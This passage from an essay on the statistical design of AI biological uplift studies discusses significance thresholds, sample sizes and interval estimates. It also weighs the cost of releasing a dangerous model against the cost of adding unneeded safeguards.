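| *P* value required | People per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the effect | Chance of missing it with 137 people per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 137 | 20% |
| Below 0.005 | 233 | 50% |

Correcting for tests of many outcomes also makes real effects harder to detect. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4, the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if accuracy had been the only outcome tested.

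*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. It argues that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and that success is too hard to measure, for such tests to make sense. It adds that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. It considers close observation more useful because it can suggest safeguards, such as refusing to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment.

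The argument is persuasive for a study as small as the pilot it comes from, which had five people in each group. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the three-day procedure. The difference is 40 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −16 to 73. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would have given a *P* value of 0.008, which does not meet the standard Kelly and colleagues propose.

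This argument is less persuasive for developers, who do face yes-or-no decisions about safeguards. Amazon and Anthropic both used uplift studies to help make such decisions. Detailed observation can explain how AI helped or misled someone, but developers also need to know how large the effect could be. An interval estimate shows this without a significance test.

The debate is partly about which mistake a threshold should prevent. A threshold of *P* < 0.005 protects developers from false alarms when it applies to the claim that AI helps. It protects the public when it applies to the claim that the effect is smaller than the margin, because a developer then needs very strong evidence to rule out a dangerous effect. A strict threshold is therefore cautious only when it applies to the claim that would do more harm if wrong.

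Decision-makers can also weigh the harm of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards against the harm of adding safeguards to a harmless one. If the first mistake were 20 times as bad as the second, safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeded 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If "dangerous" meant at least doubling success on a typical laboratory task, the 13% probability from the trial by Hong and colleagues would justify safeguards, even though the trial found no statistically significant uplift on any task in the full group. If it meant a fivefold increase, the same trial would not justify them.

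The result depends on the ratio of the harm from an attack to the harm from unnecessary safeguards, which no trial can measure. Unnecessary safeguards harm the developer itself, through delays and lost customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. The developer may therefore choose a lower ratio than the public would.
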